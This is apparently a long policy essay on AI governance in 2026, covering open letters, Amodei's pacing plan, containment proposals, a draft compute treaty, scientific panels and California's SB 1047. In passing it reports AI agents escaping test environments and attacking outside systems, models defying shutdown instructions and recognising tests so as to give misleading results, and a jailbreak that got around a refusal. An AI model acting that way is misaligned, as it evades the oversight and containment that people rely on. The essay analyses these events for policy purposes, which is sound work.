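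Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went through the letter clause by clause. He objected to the opening, in which the signatories write that AI could bring a "dramatically better future" but that this is "not guaranteed". He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement with the better commutes it could bring. He also thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean recent break-ins by AI models, while signatories could privately take it to mean machines displacing humanity. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Still, he was glad the letter existed.

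Mowshowitz agreed with most of this and preferred Soares's clause, but defended the published one. He thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important signatories. They asked for preparation rather than action, chose "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and left the worst dangers unstated, so that people with different views of the risk could sign. He thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. Soares considered the phrase "Building on work already underway" a way of pretending that the companies had matters under control. Mowshowitz read it more simply as a pitch to the White House, which had begun that work.

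The signatories' comments support Mowshowitz. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. The three would probably not all have signed Soares's version, though nobody knows how many of the 1,324 signatories would have refused.

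Soares is right about the drawback of a vague letter, however. A senator could cite it in support of a ban treaty or of a small research grant for monitoring chips. Tim Fist, another commentator, noted that it neither described an intervention nor gave evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought that including either would have been a serious mistake. If the purpose was to show politicians and colleagues that concern was widespread, he is probably right. John Schulman, one of the signatories, told reporters that the letter "helps establish common knowledge", which the organisers of the 2023 sentence also wanted to do. But the letter adds less than that sentence did, because it is the field's second general expression of concern.

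A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter raised a different doubt, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. OpenAI's employees could threaten to resign, but they have no similar leverage over the US government.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September President Trump rejected a slowdown but agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The letter appeared less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, so its influence can't be separated from the attack's.

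### Amodei's essay

Amodei borrowed the July letter's title for a more definite plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was starting to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Under his definition of pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, but training wouldn't halt.

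In the first step of Amodei's plan, each company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuous access like an employee's, so that the team could check the company's training methods and safety promises and report incidents. He compares these teams to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He admits that this would need government help, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

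Amodei could be specific because he wrote alone, but this also made him the subject of the debate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern, since outside evaluators would do the checking and he wants governments to require them. However, the plan doesn't settle who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish. These details matter because evaluators can depend on the companies they evaluate, as METR did when it needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

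Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less welcoming. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

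In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added more detail, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz discussed each element in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supported independent audits of risk assessments but didn't know how to write the requirement so that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy it only on paper. He also reported that companies had let evaluators in but given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

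That last criticism is possible only because Amodei had promised something specific. A promise to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority would be too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken it.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

Over the summer, AI models at several companies had escaped poorly isolated tests and broken into other organisations' systems. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that he and others drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The signatories came from 34 countries. Published counts range from 406 to 463 signatures, probably because the list kept growing.

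dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the experts' three recommendations at length. The first is that organisations working with cyber-capable models should adopt strong containment at once, starting by air-gapping the models (cutting them off from outside networks). The second is that governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access. The third is that organisations should have to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make the failures public.

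The recommendation to isolate models is the one best supported by the signatories' expertise. Someone who builds or attacks computer systems can say which connections a test needs and how an agent might get through them. The signatories also admit that ordinary precautions would have prevented some of the incidents, which they call "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". That explanation is more useful to an engineer than another warning about loss of control, and people who disagree about superintelligence can accept it. LeCun did not sign, but his view that these were engineering failures is consistent with calling for better engineering.

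Even this recommendation has gaps. The signatories do not define "cyber-capable", which could cover most good coding models, since they can find some security flaws. The signatories also apply the air gap both to organisations that test models and to those that deploy them. A laboratory can run a test on a sealed network, though a model may behave differently there. A company whose customers reach its model over the internet can't seal it off in the same way, and would need to know whether blocking the model's own outgoing connections is enough.

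Only some questions about reporting are technical. Researchers know what other laboratories could learn from an escape. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed the proposal, compares reporting with the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) also reports his view that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations. But someone has to decide how long to keep a weakness secret while other companies fix it, and how to weigh a victim's privacy against the public's interest in knowing. These are value judgements, which the proposal postpones by saying "eventually".

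An earlier proposal, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), is much more specific about reporting. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety case a developer has made to the government. The developer would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. Under that definition, an agent's escape would count as an incident even if it did no damage, provided the developer had claimed that escape was impossible. A critic could object that this rewards developers who claim very little. The October clause does not say what counts as a containment failure, so no one can object to its definition in this way.

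Of the three recommendations, the proposal for an international body draws least on the signatories' training. Computer scientists can judge the body's technical standards, but they have no special knowledge of how to fund it, what would make China and the United States join, or whether it should have powers of inspection. Another group of scientists had already asked in 2024 for a body that would make states adopt model registration, disclosure and tripwires, meaning test results that trigger action, according to Fortune (2024). The October signatories sensibly left the body's powers for governments to discuss, but readers who see 400 scientists' names may assume that they vouch equally for all three recommendations.

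The organisers could have avoided this by letting people sign each recommendation separately. A government would then learn, for instance, that 450 people supported isolation and 300 supported a new body, and how many of the 450 work on security. Adding detail would also have lost fewer signatures, because someone who disliked one recommendation could still have signed the others. Open letters rarely use separate counts, perhaps because a single total makes a better headline.

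The European Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had stated the Commission's position four days before the letter appeared, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, so part of the proposal would duplicate it in Europe. But a European regulator has limited power over a test in California, and it is less clear how far the Act applies to unreleased models.

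Canada was already considering something similar. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September, so if the G7 creates one, the idea will predate the October letter.

By contrast, more than 100 organisations had signed a letter in August calling for stronger defences against AI cyberattacks, with frontier developers providing "significant funding". The signatories included companies that would have to pay, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the letter gave no amounts.

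### A complete draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI took the opposite approach in November 2025 and drafted a whole agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep using the applications they already have. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

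An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a small unregistered cluster of 16 running at full speed would need about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. Its owner would have to hide the work the whole time. Someone who could make ten such clusters work together could finish in about ten weeks, so the coalition would also need to track who buys chips.

This much detail gives critics more to attack. Training Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a model that is already out of date. A low limit leaves a margin for better training methods, but opponents can say that it would shut down legitimate research. A university department could also afford sixteen H100s. The research ban is even easier to attack. A paper on training models with less compute could help both a hospital and someone trying to evade the limit,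 and an official would have to decide whether its author may publish it. In the United States, that would probably lead to a constitutional challenge.

A treaty also has to specify what happens when a country cheats or refuses to join, and any government considering one would ask its military about the inspections. No government has adopted the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist and that new methods could weaken it.

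The main benefit of writing everything down is that people can raise objections like these. Someone who thinks 10²⁴ is too low can propose 10²⁵ and work out how many more chips a cheat would need. An expert on chip smuggling can test the register without accepting MIRI's view of extinction. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for just this kind of tool. Signatories who want to know what such tools might look like could start with this draft, even if they would never sign the draft itself.

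### Experts against a restriction

In June 2026 another group of experts opposed government controls in an open letter. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released that week. Officials cited national security and a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied. Two days later Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and other security leaders published the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", addressed to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director.

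The signatories specifically asked for the order to be lifted. They argued that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the jailbreak only allowed them to review code for weaknesses. They wrote that other models could do similar work, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Two days after publication there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

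For the longer term, the signatories asked for a process rather than a policy. They wanted consultation with industry and academia, democratic rule-making, and enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem (Defense One, 2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that some signatories disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all but agreed on how a government should go about it. Their exact request lost them little support because it concerned a single order they all opposed.

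Most of their case falls within their expertise. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, had read the research paper behind the order. In it, researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the models worse at repairing software.

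But Moussouris also wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. If so, the other signers were judging evidence they had not seen, much as the public does with a company's internal tests. They were also guessing about intelligence matters when they said that the Chinese government probably has better models than it has published. Many of them run companies that sell security or depend on such tools. They may still be right about the code, but their 150 signatures added less support to Moussouris's account than readers might assume.

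The June and October letters were mostly about different things, though a senator who compared them might think that experts had contradicted themselves. Stamos's group wanted people to have wider access to powerful models, while the October signatories wanted to limit what a model can reach. The two demands would conflict if a security team needed a model to examine live systems over the internet, and neither letter is detailed enough to settle that case.

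The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). That was just over two weeks after the letter, but the timing does not show that the signatories changed the government's mind, because Anthropic and its customers had their own reasons to press for the same result.

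## Scientific panels and the search for consensus

Members of a scientific panel study the evidence first and then try to write an account of it that they can all accept. By contrast, most of the security experts who asked the government to restore access to Anthropic's models had apparently not read the research paper behind the restriction.

Governments pool advice this way partly because no single adviser knows enough about computer security, labour economics and child development to cover AI alone. Pooling can also cancel out individual mistakes, as long as the experts don't all make the same ones. Suppose each expert's estimate of some quantity typically misses by an amount σ. The average of *n* estimates then typically misses by

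σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*),

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. If 40 experts make unrelated errors (ρ = 0), their average misses by only 16% as much as one expert does. If ρ is 0.3, it misses by 56% as much, and another thousand similar experts would improve that only to 55%. A panel therefore gains more from members with different training and employers than from extra members.

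### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

Bommasani divides the work of informing policy into generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. METR generated evidence when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Synthesis would mean collecting the studies of models that cheat in tests, discarding the unreliable ones and reporting what the rest show. A consensus would form once enough of this evidence had built up and experts generally agreed on how testers should score cheating. A small team can write a good synthesis in private, but it can't create a consensus that way because people who had no chance to object have little reason to accept the result.

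NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet Bommasani points out that researchers still knew very little about what people use the largest models for. Surveys of existing work bring less prestige than new findings, so ambitious researchers have less reason to write them. Bommasani found one strong mechanism for synthesizing AI research and no established one for building consensus.

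### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Most proposals for a scientific panel on AI borrow from the IPCC, the climate panel that the UN set up in 1988. According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts and submit each nominee's CV, publications and field. A bureau of experts chooses authors for their knowledge of the topic and to balance countries, institutions, disciplines and genders. Each author then joins one of three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of warming, or ways to limit it, so specialists in one area don't have to vouch for findings in another.

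The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they find wording they can all defend, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations or use the IPCC's likelihood terms to show how unsure they are.

Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Reviewers sent about 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume on physical science, and its authors had to respond to them. An assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Mistakes still get through, such as the 2007 assessment's baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked an outside council of science academies to examine the whole procedure.

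Most officials read only the Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates go through it line by line, and the scientists can refuse any change that misstates the evidence. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over one adjective before accepting that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate.

The scientists' veto is better at stopping false statements than at preventing omissions. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed from a summary the graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material stayed in the full report, but ministers who read only the summary never saw it.

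In return, governments that have approved an IPCC summary should not reopen its findings in the UN climate talks. A minister can hardly dismiss a sentence that her own delegate accepted. But governments can still decline to act on the findings. The United States, for example, approved IPCC summaries for decades but has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, which in practice lets it make conditional statements. In 2021, for example, it reported that the world could emit about 500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. It could not tell governments to aim for 1.5°C, or to get there by taxing petrol. It may also compare the costs and effects of different policies, and point out that a government's plans will miss its own target.

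A similar panel on AI could report that an air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, and estimate how much an air gap slows down research, but it could not recommend that Congress require one. The line between reporting and recommending is not completely firm, because a panel that devotes ten pages to one danger and one page to another also influences what governments do.

### The International AI Safety Report

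Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and he and 95 other experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a panel from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advises the chair. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish.

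The writers describe what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. They recommend no policies, leaving governments to decide whether to license developers, pause training or make any safeguard compulsory.

They also don't limit themselves to peer-reviewed work. They judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly its authors describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. This suits a field in which companies and researchers publish much of the important evidence themselves, but it requires readers to trust the writers' judgement of sources.

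The writers report agreement where they find it. In the 2025 edition, they noted a broad consensus that people should judge the release of an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other tools already allow. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk is. Bommasani considers the report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but he would not ask its writers to build consensus as well, because the synthesis alone takes over a hundred people many months.

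### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from Secretary-General António Guterres's shortlist. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. US opposition matters despite the wide margin, because American companies hold much of the evidence the panel needs.

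The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI.

In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested and could give misleading results. The panel did not expect human supervision alone to solve this, since having a person check every step of an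 agent's work does not automatically improve the outcome.

The panel considered existing safeguards too weak for open models and even for closed ones, where a company keeps the model on its own servers and has the most power to prevent misuse. A developer who publishes a model has almost no such power, because anyone can retrain it.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make consequential decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The panel called this serious but not insurmountable, and suggested harder tests that keep changing, better methods for examining what happens inside a model, and continued monitoring after release. All three would produce evidence sooner, but the last two depend heavily on information that companies hold, so the dilemma is partly about access as well as time.

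The panel had three months to write its report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the economics chapter gives the share as roughly 60%, for American employment only, and counts from 1940. An IPCC reviewer would probably have caught the discrepancy. The panel will prepare its next annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

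| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments may do to the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through the advisory panel | Nothing |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with short briefs in between |
| How readers learn of disagreement | Likelihood terms and competing interpretations | An account of where and why experts disagree | A note that members need not endorse every point |

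On 21 September the panel published the first of its short briefs, about the Hugging Face attack. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) gives two readings of the incident. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take their uncertainty as reassurance.

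This is close to what a non-prescriptive mandate requires. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been less careful elsewhere. In its press release of 1 July, Ressa declared that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high", which is a value judgement. In the preliminary report, the members called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists. They may be right, but readers could reasonably question whether a UN panel is impartial when it recommends a UN-based platform.

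### Interests, states and disagreement

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a week after the report, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden object that the panel published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The researchers say this is not evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

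The criticism has some force, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. Tucker and colleagues compare three ways to handle such ties. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a committee review confidential forms. They prefer the public database. In the panel's defence, the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, 23 years after it was founded. But publishing 40 forms would take little work, and outsiders can look up a member's employer much more easily than a member's shares.

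Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do with IPCC summaries. According to the panel's September press release, the UN does not review or approve the findings. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, but the secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own views on AI policy. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation.

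In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. He says credibility comes from rigorous methods and freedom from political influence, while legitimacy comes from governments' sense that the panel responds to their priorities. He warns that nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore it if they have no part in it.

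During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the UN panel's administration and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The states could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. By contrast, an assembly of all the IPCC's member governments sets its rules. The UN panel's freedom let it report in three months and publish sentences that some governments would have struck out. But no government has accepted those sentences, and the United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, voted against appointing the panel's members.

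Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but it presented a "broad consensus" and noted that no member had to endorse every point. Ressa confirmed that the panel would include a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

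The complaint is more justified for some chapters than for others. On jobs, the panel cited both a study that found a 15% relative decline in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations and Danish data that showed almost no effect. On control, it presented no competing view, although many scientists hold one. Readers can't tell whether all 40 members agreed about control or a few disagreed but didn't object.

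Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own models and then relies on the companies' evidence. For example, much of the panel's account of how well AI finds software flaws comes from Anthropic's reports on its own model, Mythos. Part of that account has some support from a user. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 after it began using such models. The panel could hardly leave out evidence that only developers have, but it could mark which findings outsiders have checked.

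### Political choices in a scientific mandate

The panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, replies that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. His main example is investment. The panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, but it also encourages poorer countries to attract private money for data centers. A country could follow this advice and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

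McNeil is right that a country cannot decide from evidence alone whether to want more AI. He is less convincing when he faults the panel for not recommending reforms to redistribute control over computing power, because its mandate forbids recommendations. The panel could answer most of his objection by describing several options, including public ownership and slower adoption, and the trade-offs of each.

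Tucker and colleagues have a different complaint about priorities: that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophe over the harms of existing systems. This criticism applies more to the publicity than to the report. The members gave whole chapters to human rights, the economy and children's safety, and described how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". But they did not explain how they had ranked their topics. An explanation would at least have let McNeil and the Umeå group argue about the same choice.

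### A proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani wrote his proposal before the UN panel existed. He wants NeurIPS to build consensus on narrow technical questions and deliberately leaves out broad ones, such as whether governments should regulate AI now. His two examples are how to design thresholds, including those for training compute, and which evaluations to trust.

European law requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tools those are. Bommasani thinks a consensus could establish which tests give consistent results and measure what they are meant to measure, and how much they cost to run. If a law required extra safeguards for any AI agent with a high score on CyBench, a test of hacking skill, legislators would need to know whether a high score means the agent can hack real systems. They would still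 have to decide how much testing a company should pay for. The search for consensus could also expose gaps, for instance if no existing test of biological danger satisfied the experts.

He suggests three trials that would need few resources. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, open a track for papers that survey scientists' views or reconcile conflicting results, and hold debates with surveys before and after. If these failed, the conference could drop the idea.

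Bommasani chose NeurIPS because scientists respect it and can take part fairly easily. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He thinks the governments' AI summits are too political for this role. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, went to the first summit in 2023 to talk about the full range of AI's risks. In 2025 her successor, JD Vance, announced that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But NeurIPS gets much of its funding from the AI industry, and many of its participants work in that industry. Bommasani would handle these conflicts of interest with rules like those for reviewing papers. A reviewer can easily step aside from one paper, but it would be harder to find enough experts on frontier models with no ties to the companies that make them.

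Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of politics. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and helps the field decide what to believe through peer review. That is a good answer for a question like whether CyBench measures hacking. It is weaker once a law refers to the conference's list of trusted tests, because a company whose model does badly on a test will have a commercial reason to get that test removed, and peer reviewers rarely face that kind of pressure.

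Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much, since some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years and others expect it to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and that people who can't agree on a risk can often agree on how to measure it. He is probably right about measurement. For example, people who dispute whether a model is dangerous could still accept METR's practice of reporting its results under several scoring rules.

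Researchers may also misjudge how much they disagree. In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing gave their own views and predicted their colleagues' views. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that larger models would solve most practical problems.

Any agreement on tests would need frequent renewal. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. An annual conference could keep up more easily than a body that reports every six years.

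Bommasani himself raises the objection that seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes, a criticism long made of the IPCC. Authors agree most easily on what they can calculate. The IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because nobody could model them well. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a search for consensus could easily play those down too.

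How a panel summarizes its experts' estimates can make a large difference. Suppose five experts put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The median is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion. The average is 8.3%, for an expected loss of $83 billion. A report that gave only the median would hide the estimates of the two most worried experts.

The UN panel avoided this by making a claim that all five could accept. Bengio said in July that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like METR's statement that none of its estimates is robust, the claim is hard to dispute but gives legislators little to act on.

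In 2021 the IPCC found a better way to report an outcome that its authors could not agree was likely. Alongside its main range for sea level rise, it stated that a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions stayed very high, and marked this as low confidence. NeurIPS could do something similar by publishing every answer to its surveys, with the reasons respondents gave for the highest and lowest ones.

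## How researchers' advice became law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI models in 2024 and asked a mixed group of experts for advice. In 2025 he signed another bill by the same senator, which drew on the group's advice. California's documents make it possible to follow closely how that advice was turned into a bill.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or help write it. SB 1047 had three: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is an AI researcher, so technical people helped draft the bill as well as endorse it.

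The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation, which would have kept university laboratories and most start-ups outside the bill's scope.

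Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

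The bill also required owners of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. A cluster counted if it could do 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about twelve days to do 10²⁶ operations.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The maximum first fine for the cheapest covered model would therefore have been about $10 million. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in weapons, AI safety, infrastructure security and open-source software, would have had to approve the agency's regulations. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation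 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Six scientists on one bill

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047 in a letter they signed with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, opposed it. All six computer scientists had worked on AI for decades, but much of their disagreement was about other subjects.

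| Argument | Made by | Kind of claim | Within the speaker's field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next generation of models could pose severe risks | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Extrapolation | Yes, though colleagues disagree |
| Fears of such a catastrophe are far-fetched | LeCun | Extrapolation | Yes, with the same qualification |
| A developer cannot foresee or control everything others do with a model | Li, Ng | Technical claim | Yes |
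| Companies would stop publishing open models, and universities and start-ups would suffer | Li, LeCun, Ng | Economic prediction | In part |
| The bill asks for little, given the danger | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Value judgement | No |
| Law should govern uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone | Ng, LeCun | Value judgement about who should bear responsibility | No |

The claim about what others do with a model has the best evidence, and both sides could use it. Li took it as a reason not to hold the original developer responsible, but someone who feared the model could conclude that the developer should be much more careful before publishing it. Computer science cannot settle who should be responsible when someone else removes the safeguards.

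Li also warned that the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on open models, because the original company might switch them off. The final text mostly addressed this concern by requiring a shutdown only of models "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's computers. But the duty to take reasonable care did cover some copies that other people had modified. Lawyers who litigate negligence are the right people to judge whether a court would find a company careless for publishing a model that someone later misused, and only Lessig, among the letter's four signatories, had legal training.

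The economic prediction was about future models, since even an open model with 400 billion parameters would typically have fallen below the bill's compute threshold. Li knew firsthand how university researchers depend on open models, so she could speak with some authority about what they would lose. Executives and lawyers at Meta, the largest American publisher of such models, would decide how to weigh the risk of a lawsuit against the benefits of publishing. LeCun worked at Meta and may have learned more about that decision from his job than from his research, but the job also gave him a stake in it.

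### The veto

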